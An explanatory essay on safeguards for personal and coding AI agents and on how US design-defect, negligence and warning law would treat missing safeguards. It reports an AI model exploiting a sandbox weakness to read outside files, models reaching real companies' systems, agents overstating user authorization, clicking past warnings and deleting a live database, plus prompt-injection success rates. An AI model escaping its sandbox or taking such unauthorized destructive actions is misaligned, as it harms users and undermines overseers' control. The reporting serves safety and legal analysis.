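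Isolation, often called sandboxing, deals with that last problem. The agent works on a separate or simulated computer that contains only the files for its task and has limited network access. If it deletes everything there, the user's machine is unaffected. The user or provider has to copy material in and results out, and running the extra computer costs money. Software that needs a live database or a company's internal systems may not work until someone allows the connection.

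Running an agent on a separate computer protects the user less with each account the agent is connected to. Dots and Muse both run on separate cloud computers, but they are useful mainly because people connect them to email, storage and shopping accounts. Dana's shared folder is on the storage company's servers, so an agent with her credentials can delete it just as easily from a separate computer as from her laptop.

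Isolation can also fail. An outside partner testing Fable 5.1 saw the model exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. In an earlier series of cybersecurity tests, a misconfiguration connected supposedly isolated Claude models to the internet, and they entered real companies' systems, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

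Spending limits restrict how much money an agent can spend, just as narrow permissions restrict what data it can access. A user might allow $100 per purchase and $300 per month. The payment service should enforce these limits, because a model instructed to stay under $100 can misread a price or overlook a delivery charge. The technology already exists, since payment cards had fixed limits long before agents. But a tight limit makes a shopping agent less useful. The average Muse purchase is over $200, so a $100 limit would block a purchase of average size. Limits also don't prevent errors below the threshold, such as a $15 subscription that renews for years or a cheap item in the wrong size.

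### Confirmation steps

In the strongest kind of confirmation step, the software around the model does not run the model's command until the user clicks a button. A weaker version only instructs the model to ask before doing anything important. The model may then fail to recognize that an action is important, or treat an earlier message as permission. In some of the workarounds Anthropic found, the model overstated what the user had authorized.

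A confirmation protects the user only if the agent cannot supply it, such as a code the service sends to the user's phone. If Railway had displayed a warning on a web page, the agent might have clicked through it, as Dana's agent did on the cancellation page.

Confirmation requests use up the user's attention. If an agent takes 60 actions to organize a wedding and the user needs ten seconds to judge each one, she would spend ten minutes approving them, much of it on harmless searches, and would probably start clicking without reading. If the agent asked only before deleting, paying or sending, she might see three requests and spend half a minute. But the provider would then have to decide in advance which actions are risky, and it will miss some. For example, moving a file looks harmless but can break a program that depends on the file's location.

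Some providers have responded by having software review the agent's actions, as in Claude Code's auto mode. OpenAI also lets Dots users write Custom Rules about what the agent may do. Software can review every action without fatigue, but Dana is more likely to know that Luis keeps his only copies in a seven-year-old folder.

### Delayed or reversible actions

Reversible deletion means the service hides a file and erases it later, often after 30 days. Delayed execution means the service schedules an action and lets the user cancel it before it runs. For example, a mail program can hold a message for ten minutes, and a subscription service can end a plan on the last day of the billing period. Both methods work even if nobody notices the mistake in advance.

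The service has to pay to store data that its customers thought they had deleted. People who delete sensitive data may also want it gone immediately, so the service needs a separate way to erase it at once, preferably one that the agent cannot use, because an agent that can empty the trash can defeat the safeguard. Backups help only if they are recent, complete and out of reach of the command that deletes the original data. PocketOS's volume-level backups did not meet the last condition.

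Undo features work best for data inside one company's systems. William Baude recovered his syllabus because Dropbox had kept the files. But no undo feature can take back a confidential email that a stranger has read, and a refund depends on the seller. For emails and purchases, a delay before the agent acts is more useful than an undo button.

### Filters for planted instructions

Prompt-injection filters can check both what an agent reads and what it tries to do. Input filters, which Anthropic calls probes, scan incoming material such as web pages, emails and files, and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. In auto mode, a classifier also checks the agent's commands and blocks dangerous ones, so an attacker who wants the agent to forward private messages has to get past both checks.

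The September 2026 system card reports how often attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded with and without these defenses:

| Test | Attempts | Success without injection filters | Success with filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 1,100 | 2.64% | 0% |
| Controlling a computer screen | 2,800 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Coding, original attacker | 8,000 | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 8,000 | 56.87% | 12.80% |

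The browsing test used 110 situations, with ten attempts in each. Anthropic developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, then tried them on newer ones. A program checked whether each attack had worked. The "with filters" column for this test refers to auto mode, which includes both the probes and the classifier for outgoing commands. Claude Cowork, the product tested, always runs the probes, so its users never encounter the setup that produced the 2.64 percent figure.

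Zero failures in 110 situations is encouraging, but it is statistically consistent with a true failure rate of almost 3 percent in similar situations. Attackers can also develop new attacks against the current model. Anthropic's earlier test of its Chrome extension was harder in this respect, because it used an adaptive attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment.

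For the coding and screen-control tests, the security company Gray Swan trained an adaptive automated attacker on the test situations and gave it 200 attempts at each one. Anthropic treats the results as a stress test because real attackers seldom know their target so well and repeated attempts increase their risk of detection. With the probes on, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 coding situations, so a filter that blocks most attempts may not stop someone who can keep trying.

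These coding figures also show an unexpected interaction between safeguards. Another Fable 5.1 filter, intended to prevent misuse for hacking, passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All of the stronger attacker's successful attacks came through the older model, and none came in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact. A provider that tests each safeguard separately could miss this kind of problem.

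Results also change quickly. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed, even without safeguards. By September, the stronger attacker succeeded in about 91 percent of its attempts against the newer Opus 5 when the probes were off. Results for screen control improved. An attacker with 200 attempts had a 57.1 percent success rate against Opus 4.6 with safeguards on, whereas in September attacks on Fable 5.1 worked in only two of 14 situations. The attackers and test situations may have changed between the two reports, so comparing them does not measure progress precisely, but it does show that a perfect result can be out of date within months.

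A separate benchmark allows a rough comparison between companies. Gray Swan built it with government AI institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States and with model developers, using 1,804 attacks from public competitions. With 15 attempts, attackers had a 1.0 percent chance of success against Fable 5.1. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best at 9.2 percent, and most were between 24 and 53 percent. Anthropic published these results about its own model and its competitors. The Claude models ran without injection-specific filters, while the other companies' models may have had extra protection. Results also differ between editions of the benchmark. The Decoder had reported a 2.0 percent success rate against Opus 5, but the rate was 4.8 percent in the September card, which included nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks.

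According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13 percent robust against indirect injection, in which the attack is hidden in outside content. That implies that about three in 100 such attacks succeed. The score for direct attacks was 99.99 percent. These figures come from a different test than Anthropic's, and the two companies' results can't be compared unless the attacks and the number of attempts are the same. OpenAI had acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder noted.

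The September card does not cover Anthropic's newest model, Fable 5.2, which the company released in November. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews that model's card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

Filters use computing time and sometimes block legitimate work. A filter that flags every email containing "please forward this", for example, would keep an office assistant from handling many ordinary requests. Filters on incoming text also can't prevent harm that arises without a planted instruction, as in the PocketOS case, where no attacker wrote to the agent.

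### Activity logs and stop controls

An activity log records what the agent read, which commands it sent and which credentials it used. The log can help an engineer repair the damage from a mistake and prevent another, though it cannot prevent the first one. If Dana's agent moved 400 files to the wrong places, a complete log would list where each one came from. The log should come from the software that runs the commands rather than from the model's own summary, and the provider has to store it where the agent cannot edit it. Detailed logs create a privacy risk, since they may contain the user's emails, addresses and purchases.

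Giving an agent its own identity also helps, because the storage company's records then show "Dana's agent" rather than "Dana". The measures OpenAI lists for always-on agents in its own operations include agent identity, monitoring, sandboxing and automatic review.

A stop control lets someone halt an agent during a task. It is easy to use, but the user must be watching and react in time. It would have helped little at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds. It is more useful for an agent that sends one mistaken email every few minutes.

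An automatic limit can stop an agent faster than a person can. A limit of 100 deletions a minute would have stopped the agent that deleted 48,000 files within the first second, with nearly all the files intact. The same limit would also interrupt a legitimate clean-up of 5,000 files, so the user would need a way to approve large jobs. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may leave half the records in each place, so a good stop control finishes or reverses the current step first.

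### What providers offer today

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of these features. It covers 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025: 12 chat products with agent tools, five browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents. The researchers read public documents, tried demonstrations where they could and invited the companies to correct the results. They did not test whether the safeguards worked.

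| Documented feature | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Detailed record of actions and reasoning | 10 |
| Sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Limits on tools and permissions | 8 |
| Defenses against prompt injection | 7 |
| Live "watch mode" for critical actions | 5 |
| No documented technical guardrails | 9 |

These counts probably understate what the products contain, because a company can build a safeguard without publishing it, and makers gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 products during the correction period. The figures are better evidence of what a customer could find out before choosing an agent. The researchers looked for public information in eight categories covering safety, evaluation and social impact, and found none for 135 of the 240 entries. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight.

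Different types of agent asked for confirmation at different points. Three command-line agents asked before sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands. Four browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. ChatGPT Agent required approval at checkout, while Perplexity's Comet browser went ahead on its own once the user had entered a request. Staufer and colleagues found that users could not easily intervene in Comet until it had finished. They also found no documented way to stop four agents that could run autonomously. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent at once.

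The survey is almost a year old and predates Dots and Muse. By autumn 2026, the largest providers were selling several of these protections together, as OpenAI does in Dots. Anthropic offers auto mode in every product that uses its Chrome connectors. Providers can therefore include isolation, confirmation steps and injection filters in consumer products at current prices, although the evidence does not show that smaller providers have adopted them as widely.

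Business platforms leave more of the safeguards to their customers. Seven of the 13 in the index described guardrails that customers could set up but did not describe any sandboxing or containment. HubSpot's Breeze, which lets companies build agents by filling in templates, requires approval for actions by default. Customers can turn that requirement off, and agents that start automatically after an event such as a database change can run without approval. Customers make these choices without being able to inspect the model inside the templates, and HubSpot cannot foresee every way the templates will be used.

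## When a missing safeguard is a design defect or negligence

A plaintiff can sue over a missing trash folder or confirmation step under product liability, negligence or both. Either claim usually depends on how the agent that did the damage compares with a safer version the provider could have offered. Courts developed the rules for this comparison in cases about barges, construction machinery and pickup trucks, so applying them to agents takes some inference.

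### What an ordinary consumer would expect

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. The test grew out of the law of warranties, which treats the sale of a product as an implied promise that it will work safely. The plaintiff does not always have to identify the engineering fault. If the brakes of a new bicycle fail on its first ride, jurors can conclude from their own experience that something was wrong with it.

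Some agent failures would suit this test. If Dana tells her agent not to spend any money and it buys a $900 camera, jurors do not need an expert to tell them what she expected. The deleted folder is a harder case, because an ordinary user may have no settled view on whether an agent should recognize that a shared folder, unopened for seven years, holds the only copies of someone's files. Muse and Dots appeared in September 2026, so the public has had about three months to form expectations of them.

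California courts have limited the consumer-expectations test to cases in which such expectations exist. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), which concerned injuries in a car crash, the Supreme Court of California held that the case was too complex for the trial judge to have given jurors a consumer-expectations instruction. An appeals court took the same approach in *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026). Mallory Harcourt left the key fob inside her Tesla, and her two-year-old son climbed in and started the car, which hit her. She relied only on the consumer-expectations test, and the trial judge ended the case after she had presented her evidence. The appeals court agreed that she had not shown that ordinary users hold "commonly accepted minimum safety assumptions" about such a situation. Jurors can picture a toddler in a driver's seat more easily than an agent choosing among storage commands,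 so a plaintiff suing over an agent's actions would take a serious risk by relying on this test alone.

Another weakness of the test is that, as Herbosch points out, developers can influence what consumers expect through the information and warnings they supply. At the extreme, a provider could make a careless agent lawful by telling everyone that it is careless. California does not allow this. Its supreme court held in 1972 that a power mower with an unguarded hole could be defective even though any buyer could see the hole.

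### The reasonable alternative design

Most American courts also weigh a design's risks against its benefits, or do only that. Lawyers call this the risk-utility test. Its best-known version is section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, published in 1998. A Restatement organizes the decisions of state courts into a set of rules, and it becomes law in a state only if that state's courts adopt it. Under section 2(b), the plaintiff has to establish three things:

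- The product posed a foreseeable risk of harm.
- A reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided that risk.
- The product was "not reasonably safe" without the alternative.

Luis would have little trouble with the first point, foreseeability. Herbosch explains that the law requires a company to foresee only the general category of harm, which answers the common objection that AI systems are too unpredictable for anyone to foresee their actions. A provider that gives an agent a delete tool can foresee that the agent will sometimes delete the wrong thing, even if nobody could have predicted that it would choose this folder.

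Luis might propose a 30-day trash folder as the alternative design. An alternative needs only to reduce the risk meaningfully, so the folder would not have to prevent every loss. Herbosch would count better interfaces for human oversight, different training data and even products without AI as possible alternatives. But a product that lacks the main advantages of an AI agent may not be a reasonable substitute for one. A conventional program that deletes files by date would have avoided Luis's loss only if Dana had set the date correctly, and it could not have sorted the rest of her files by subject.

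Plaintiffs will find it much easier to propose a safeguard than a better model. Herbosch gives the example of a self-driving car crash, where the victim has to show that the developer should have anticipated and tested that particular scenario, even though nobody can test them all. A plaintiff who argued that more training would have taught Dana's agent to recognize an archive would face the same difficulty, and experts would dispute how the model works. Proposing a trash folder doesn't require explaining the model, and an engineer can describe the folder in a sentence, estimate its cost and show that it works in other software.

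The third point must be shown separately because a safer alternative does not automatically make the original defective. Almost any product could be slightly safer. Herbosch calls the "not reasonably safe" standard inherently ambiguous. He suggests that courts might compare an agent's risks with those of doing the same job without AI, though not as their only test. Evidence that human assistants delete the wrong folder twice as often as agents do would help the provider, but it would help less if a two-line software change would have halved the agents' errors.

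The requirement to prove an alternative design has been contentious since before the Restatement appeared. James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, the law professors who drafted the Restatement, defend the requirement as the majority position in American courts. Their paper *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design* adds that it applies in most design cases but not all, and that consumer expectations cannot work as a test on their own. Critics thought the drafters had taken sides. According to a 2014 article by the law firm Bradley, Frank Vandall wrote in 1994 that the requirement "contravenes the foundational policies of products liability law", and Patrick Lavelle later linked it to special interest groups. Some states still balance risks and benefits without requiring an alternative design, and a few rely on consumer expectations alone. The amount of engineering evidence needed in a case against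 an agent's provider can therefore depend on where the injured person sues.

### California's two-part test

California combines both approaches and puts more of the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Its rule comes from *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978). Ray Barker was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader, a machine that raises building materials to upper floors. While he was lifting lumber on steeply sloping ground, the load tipped and his coworkers shouted at him to jump. He jumped, and a falling piece of lumber hit him.

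Barker's experts listed safeguards that the loader lacked, including outriggers to steady it, a seat belt, a roll bar, and an automatic lock on the lever that kept the load level. The manufacturer's experts responded to each point, saying, for example, that a seat belt would have made it harder for the operator to escape. The jury sided with the manufacturer ten to two, but the state supreme court reversed the judgment because the trial judge had told jurors to ask whether the loader was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use".

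The court held that a plaintiff can prove a design defect in two ways. One is to show that the product failed the consumer-expectations test. The other is to show that the design caused the injury, in which case the manufacturer loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors can consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had for the product and its users.

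This shift in the burden of proof could decide an agent case. The court shifted the burden because the relevant technical facts are "peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer". An agent's provider likewise knows how often its agents delete the wrong file, how many users approve a request without reading it and what storage costs. Under section 2(b), Luis would have to obtain this information and build a case from it. Under *Barker*, he would have to prove that the agent's design caused his loss, and gaps in the evidence about costs and benefits would then count against the provider.

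Under *Barker*, a manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution can still be liable if jurors conclude, with hindsight, that the design is unsafe for users or bystanders. A provider might have tested its agent for six months and sincerely believed that nobody would connect shared folders. That would help it against a negligence claim, but it would not settle whether the agent was safe enough, which is the issue in a design defect claim. In practice, negligence and design defect claims often succeed or fail together because jurors consider the same alternatives and costs for both.

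### Learned Hand's formula

Negligence law has its own version of the comparison, which Judge Learned Hand expressed as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. On 4 January 1944, workers from a tug adjusted the lines of a row of barges in New York Harbor. The row broke loose, and one of the barges, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the bargee, the man in charge of the barge, had left 21 hours earlier.

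Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L.

This form of the formula assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss. If the precaution prevents only part of it, the right comparison is between B and the reduction in expected loss.

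Hand put no numbers into his formula, and his ruling was narrow. He wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", and he left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night. He held only that, in a crowded wartime harbor, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours unless the bargee had an excuse. A bargee aboard could not have stopped the collision, so the owner recovered its collision damages in full. But he could have called for help before the barge sank, so the owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

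A missing safeguard for an agent needs to be analyzed the same way. If the agent reads Dana's private messages and then deletes a folder, a trash folder would have prevented only the harm from the deletion.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a provider's agents carry out a million deletions a month. Ten of them are wrong, and each wrong deletion costs somebody $2,000, so the total loss is $20,000 a month.

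Suppose the provider makes users confirm every deletion. Each confirmation takes 5 seconds, and the users' time is worth $40 an hour, so a million confirmations take about 1,389 hours and cost about $55,600. Some users click without reading, so the step catches only half the errors and saves $10,000. Hand's formula does not require this precaution because it costs more than it saves. That would be true even if users caught every error, which would save $20,000.

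Now suppose that 5 percent of the deletions cannot be undone and that these account for 80 percent of the loss, or $16,000. Confirming only those 50,000 deletions takes about 69 hours and costs about $2,800. If users again catch half the errors, the step saves $8,000. Because the saving exceeds the cost, a provider that omits the step is negligent under the formula. The step would pay for itself even if users caught only 18 percent of the errors.

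The two versions lead to opposite results for the same agent, so courts need to examine a particular safeguard rather than confirmation steps in general. The plaintiff chooses which missing safeguard to base the claim on and would be wise to choose the narrower, less burdensome one. The provider cannot answer that claim by showing that confirming everything would be absurd.

Comparing safeguards individually also keeps a wasteful precaution from passing the test because it is grouped with a good one. If each wrong deletion cost $12,000 instead of $2,000, confirming every deletion would pass as a package, because it would cost $55,600 and save $60,000. But $48,000 of that saving would come from the 5 percent of deletions that cannot be undone. Confirming the other 950,000 would cost about $52,800 and save only $12,000.

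The formula includes burdens and losses no matter who bears them. Users spend time on confirmations, and outsiders such as Luis may suffer much of the loss, so a provider that counted only its own burdens and losses would leave out both.

### Delayed deletion as an alternative

Besides adding a confirmation step, the provider could protect against errors in the 50,000 deletions that cannot be undone by holding the files for 30 days before erasing them. In the invented example, suppose each deletion averages one gigabyte and storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month. Holding a month's deletions then costs $1,000, and handling requests to restore files costs another $500. If people notice three quarters of the errors, measured by value, within the 30 days, the delay saves $12,000.

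| Safeguard | Monthly cost | Loss prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm every deletion | $55,600 | $10,000 | −$45,600 |
| Confirm deletions that cannot be undone | $2,800 | $8,000 | $5,200 |
| Hold those deletions for 30 days | $1,500 | $12,000 | $10,500 |
| Hold them and also confirm them | $4,300 | $14,000 | $9,700 |

On these numbers, the delay is cheaper than the confirmation step and prevents more harm. With the delay in place, only $4,000 of loss remains among these deletions. A confirmation step that catches half of it would save $2,000 but cost $2,800, so a plaintiff could no longer show that leaving it out was unreasonable. A provider with neither safeguard, however, is exposed to claims about both.

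The example's weak point is its assumption that people will notice the error in time. Nobody had opened Luis's folder for seven years, so another 30 days might have passed without anyone looking. Agents that tidy up tend to choose rarely used files, so errors may go unnoticed more often than the example assumes. Luis should therefore propose a more specific design, in which the service emails everyone who shares a folder before erasing it. The email costs almost nothing to send and reaches the person who knows what the folder is worth.

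Some users want sensitive files erased immediately, and under *Barker* jurors can also count this as a disadvantage of the delay. A separate option for immediate erasure would largely solve that problem.

### Custom and voluntary standards

Lawyers seldom have a table of costs in real cases, so they argue from indirect evidence of what was reasonable. Defendants often point out that nobody else in the industry used the missing safeguard. The leading answer to this argument is another of Hand's opinions, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale arrived, and each tug lost a barge. Radio forecasts had predicted worsening winds, and four other tows had taken shelter. The two tugs missed the forecasts because their masters' personal radios did not work.

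Hand held the tugs responsible even though only one shipping line supplied its tugs with radios. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but said an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". The radios were cheap, reasonably reliable and the only source of weather forecasts at sea. The evidence of causation was also unusually good, because one master admitted that he would have sought shelter if he had heard a similar forecast.

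A plaintiff could use the same argument about agents. Staufer and colleagues found documented limits on tools and permissions for only eight of 30 agents at the end of 2025. Under Hand's reasoning, the provider of one of the other 22 could not defend itself just by showing that most agents also lacked documented limits. The plaintiff could cite the eight as evidence that such limits were feasible, but would still have to show that they were affordable and would have prevented the loss.

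Custom can also help a defendant, as it did in *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp.* (2018). William Kim lost control of his 2005 Toyota pickup on a wet mountain road and was left paralyzed. He argued that the truck should have come standard with stability control, a system that brakes individual wheels to prevent skids. Toyota sold it as part of an optional package. Kim's expert put the cost at $300 to $350 per truck, and one of Toyota's own engineers had recommended making it standard. Toyota replied that pickup buyers cared about price and had little interest in the feature, and that no competitor offered it on pickups even as an option. The jury found for Toyota.

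The Supreme Court of California upheld the verdict. It explained that a manufacturer in a strict liability case can use industry custom as evidence about the design itself, since competitors' decisions may reflect their own research into safety, cost and usefulness. The manufacturer cannot use custom to show that it behaved reasonably, because its behavior is not the issue. The weight of the evidence therefore depends on why competitors made the same choice. Five providers' decision to omit confirmation steps is informative if they tested the steps and found that users ignored them, but not if they simply copied one another's default settings.

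Plaintiffs can use comparisons too. Kim's lawyers pointed out that the major carmakers, including Toyota, already fitted stability control as standard on sport-utility vehicles, which the lawyers argued had similar risks. A plaintiff suing over an agent could ask why a provider requires approval for a $20 purchase but not for deleting a client's archive.

Voluntary standards, such as a trade association's, work in much the same way. A provider's compliance with a standard helps its defense, and a departure helps the plaintiff, but neither is conclusive. Kim's side accepted that technical standards can be relevant, depending on the quality of the research behind them. A standard based on tests of whether users read approval screens would deserve more weight than one that records what the association's members already do.

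### The provider's own records

A company's own safety policies can be more damaging evidence than an industry standard because they show what the company thought necessary. Suppose a provider's internal rules require approval before an agent deletes shared files, but its engineers release a version without that step. Courts generally let jurors hear about such a departure but do not treat it as negligence in itself. If they did, a company could protect itself by writing weak rules or none at all.

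Known incidents help to prove that a risk was foreseeable and that P was not negligible. Courts usually require earlier accidents to be substantially similar to the plaintiff's, though they tend to be less strict when the plaintiff uses them only to show that the company had notice. After the PocketOS deletion in April 2026, a provider of coding agents would have difficulty claiming that it didn't know an agent could use a stray access token to delete a live database. The incident would be weaker evidence in a case about a personal agent that buys the wrong camera. The provider's support records may contain the best evidence. In Luis's case, 50 complaints about deleted shared folders would be stronger evidence of the risk than one famous incident of a different kind.

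In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns companies that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. He advises them to document their risk controls. These records help a provider only if they show real decisions. A memo that compares three ways of protecting shared folders and explains the choice could persuade a jury, but one that identifies the danger and postpones the work until after the launch would be strong evidence for the plaintiff.

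A safeguard that the provider built but switched off by default settles several points in the plaintiff's favor. It was feasible, the provider knew how to make it, and the burden of turning it on is mostly inconvenience. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, give a hypothetical in which a consumer AI app has filters, rate limits and prompts that escalate risky situations, but the company disables them by default because they make it harder to attract users. Internal data show that people use the app less when they can see the safeguards. After a vulnerable person suffers serious harm, the plaintiff's lawyers tell the jury, "They didn't have to design it this way," and compare what the company released with what it could have released.

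The scenario is invented, and it comes from lawyers at BakerHostetler who are warning companies about very large verdicts. But in *Kim*, a real jury heard about an optional safety feature and an engineer's recommendation and still sided with the manufacturer. Much will depend on why the provider chose the default. A provider that turned off confirmations for harmless searches because users had stopped reading them can defend that decision as a safety measure. It will have more difficulty if it turned off confirmations for permanent deletions because they reduced sign-ups.

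### Fixes made after the accident

Providers can update an agent within days, so a plaintiff will often find that the provider added the missing safeguard soon after the accident. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the plaintiff cannot use such a fix to prove negligence, a design defect or the need for a warning. Without this rule, a company might hesitate to make its product safer while a lawsuit was possible. The plaintiff can still use the fix for other purposes, such as showing that the safeguard was feasible if the provider denies it. A provider can usually prevent that use by conceding that it could have added the safeguard and arguing only that it was unnecessary.

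The rule covers only measures the company took after the plaintiff's own injury. Suppose the provider added a trash folder for business customers in March, after complaints, and Luis lost his pictures in May on a consumer account that still lacked one. Luis could tell the jury about the March change. When software changes every week, whether the jury hears about an update may depend on the exact dates of the update and the accident.

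State rules can be more generous to plaintiffs. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's supreme court held that the state's similar rule does not apply to strict product liability claims. It reasoned that a mass manufacturer would be foolish to leave a defect in place, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence out of one. That reasoning fits a provider with millions of users, which has strong reasons to fix a dangerous tool quickly.

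### Whether fault is enough

Under all these tests except consumer expectations, liability depends on whether the provider could reasonably have done better. In the worked example, the 30-day delay is the best single safeguard, but $8,000 of loss still occurs every month. No available precaution against that remaining loss is worth its cost, so the provider is not at fault and the victims bear the loss. Under strict liability the provider would pay it, which would cost less than a cent per deletion when spread over a million deletions.

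Hawthorne writes in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties, companies and users must consider whether negligence provides an adequate framework. Similarly, American law has long made blasters pay for the damage they cause regardless of fault, because blasting remains dangerous however careful the crew is. Herbosch cites a 2024 article by Renee Henson that would extend this rule for abnormally dangerous activities to AI.

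The blasting rule fits agents poorly. Courts reserve it for activities that carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful, and that are not in common use. A deleted folder is not physical harm in the usual sense, and millions of people already use personal agents. The argument for applying it would be stronger for an agent that controls industrial equipment.

Herbosch would reach a similar goal with smaller changes to existing law. He thinks, on economic grounds, that developers should ordinarily be strictly liable to outsiders. A victim who does not know an agent is involved cannot take precautions against it, so leaving the loss with that victim makes nobody more careful. He thinks deployers should be liable only for unreasonable conduct, judged by a standard that rises as they learn more about the agent's limits. He finds that current law falls short of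 this mainly because most AI errors count as design defects.

Herbosch's main remedy is to treat inadequate training as a manufacturing defect, but this depends on how the product is defined. If the product includes the training process, flawed training is part of the design. If the product is only the finished model, meaning the numerical parameters that turn inputs into outputs, training resembles manufacturing and bad data resemble defective raw material. Herbosch acknowledges that no established case law treats training data this way. He also suggests that courts could apply the reasonable-alternative-design test more rigorously and, where a human could do the job, consider using no AI as an alternative.

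The manufacturing theory might cover accidents such as the faulty exercises that taught Anthropic's model to guess credentials, but it does little to help a plaintiff who complains of a missing safeguard. An agent without a trash folder was built as its provider planned, so Luis would still have to prove a design defect. Strict liability for training flaws would help him only if he could show that such a flaw made the agent choose his folder, which is probably harder than showing that the folder should have been recoverable.

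### Innovation and proof

Herbosch takes seriously the usual objection that strict liability would discourage useful products, because AI tools can create benefits that their makers cannot charge for. A self-driving car makes the roads safer for cyclists, who pay the carmaker nothing. Developers would build too little if they had to pay for all the harm their products cause but could charge for only some of the benefits. When a system's benefits extend well beyond its users, he would therefore have society share some of the cost, for example through compulsory insurance or public subsidies. This argument is weaker for an agent that tidies files or buys cameras, since most of the benefit goes to the customer who pays for it. Strict liability could also encourage people to adopt agents, because users would know that they would receive compensation for a serious error.

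Strict liability can lead a provider to interrupt users too often, unless customers complain or leave. In the worked example, a provider that had to pay for every wrong deletion would still adopt the 30-day delay, which costs $1,500 and saves it $12,000. But it might also add confirmations, because these would reduce its liability by another $2,000 while its users would bear the $2,800 cost in lost time.

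Supporters of strict liability also argue that fault is hard to prove. Under a fault-based rule, an ordinary person has to show what a technology company should have done differently, while the company has the records and the experts. Luis might spend $30,000 on an expert to recover $10,000. Strict liability would remove much of that expense, which is one attraction of the European Union's no-fault rule for defective products.

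Luis would still have to prove that the agent deleted the folder, rather than Dana or a synchronization error, and that he lost what he says he lost. Unless the law made providers pay for every harmful action, he would also have to prove a defect. A rule that did go that far would have to deal with the user who asks for a deletion and later regrets it. The Supreme Court of California tried to avoid this result in *Barker* by not making the manufacturer an insurer for every injury its product causes.

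Legislators or courts could make these cases easier to prove while still requiring fault. They could extend *Barker*'s approach and require a provider to justify a missing safeguard once the plaintiff has shown that the agent's design caused the loss. Herbosch also suggests treating good record-keeping as part of a developer's duty of care. A provider that kept no log of its agent's commands would then find it hard to show that it had been careful. These changes would help people like Luis most, because they can easily name the missing safeguard but the provider holds the facts about its cost. The changes would not help people harmed by errors that no reasonable safeguard would have caught.

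## What a provider must warn about, and when a warning is not enough

Luis could also sue over the provider's failure to warn Dana that her agent might delete files other people rely on. Companies have a reason to prefer warnings to safeguards, because a provider can add a sentence to a screen in an afternoon, while a new safeguard may take months to build. But courts accept a warning in place of a safeguard only within limits.

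### Which risks call for a warning

Under section 2(c) of the *Restatement Third, Torts* (Henderson, 1997), a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm and the product is not reasonably safe without them. The rule has the same structure as the one for design defects, with a reasonable warning in place of a reasonable alternative design. Luis would therefore have to explain what the missing warning should have contained.

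A company has to warn only of risks it knew about or could reasonably have discovered. No provider could now plausibly claim to be unaware of prompt injection.

The Restatement's comments exclude obvious and generally known dangers from the duty to warn. Telling people what they already know rarely makes them safer, and it can distract them from less familiar risks. Ausness likewise says the duty does not cover hazards the average consumer should know about. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) cites a Florida case in which an appeals court reversed a jury verdict for a plaintiff who had stood on top of a nine-foot piece of equipment, because the danger of falling off was obvious.

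Whether an agent's danger is obvious depends on how broadly one describes it. Most people know that AI systems make mistakes, but far fewer know that deleting a shared folder can remove it for everyone, or that hidden text in an email can make an agent forward the user's inbox. A provider will prefer the broad description, while a plaintiff will prefer the specific one. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal judge in Miami had to choose between two such descriptions.

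### Benavides v. Tesla

*Benavides* is the closest case to an agent dispute that a jury has decided. Software was steering a car, the distracted owner was supposed to supervise the software, and the victims were outsiders. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near Key Largo using a set of features called Autopilot. He dropped his phone, reached down for it and drove through a T-intersection at 62 miles per hour. His car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

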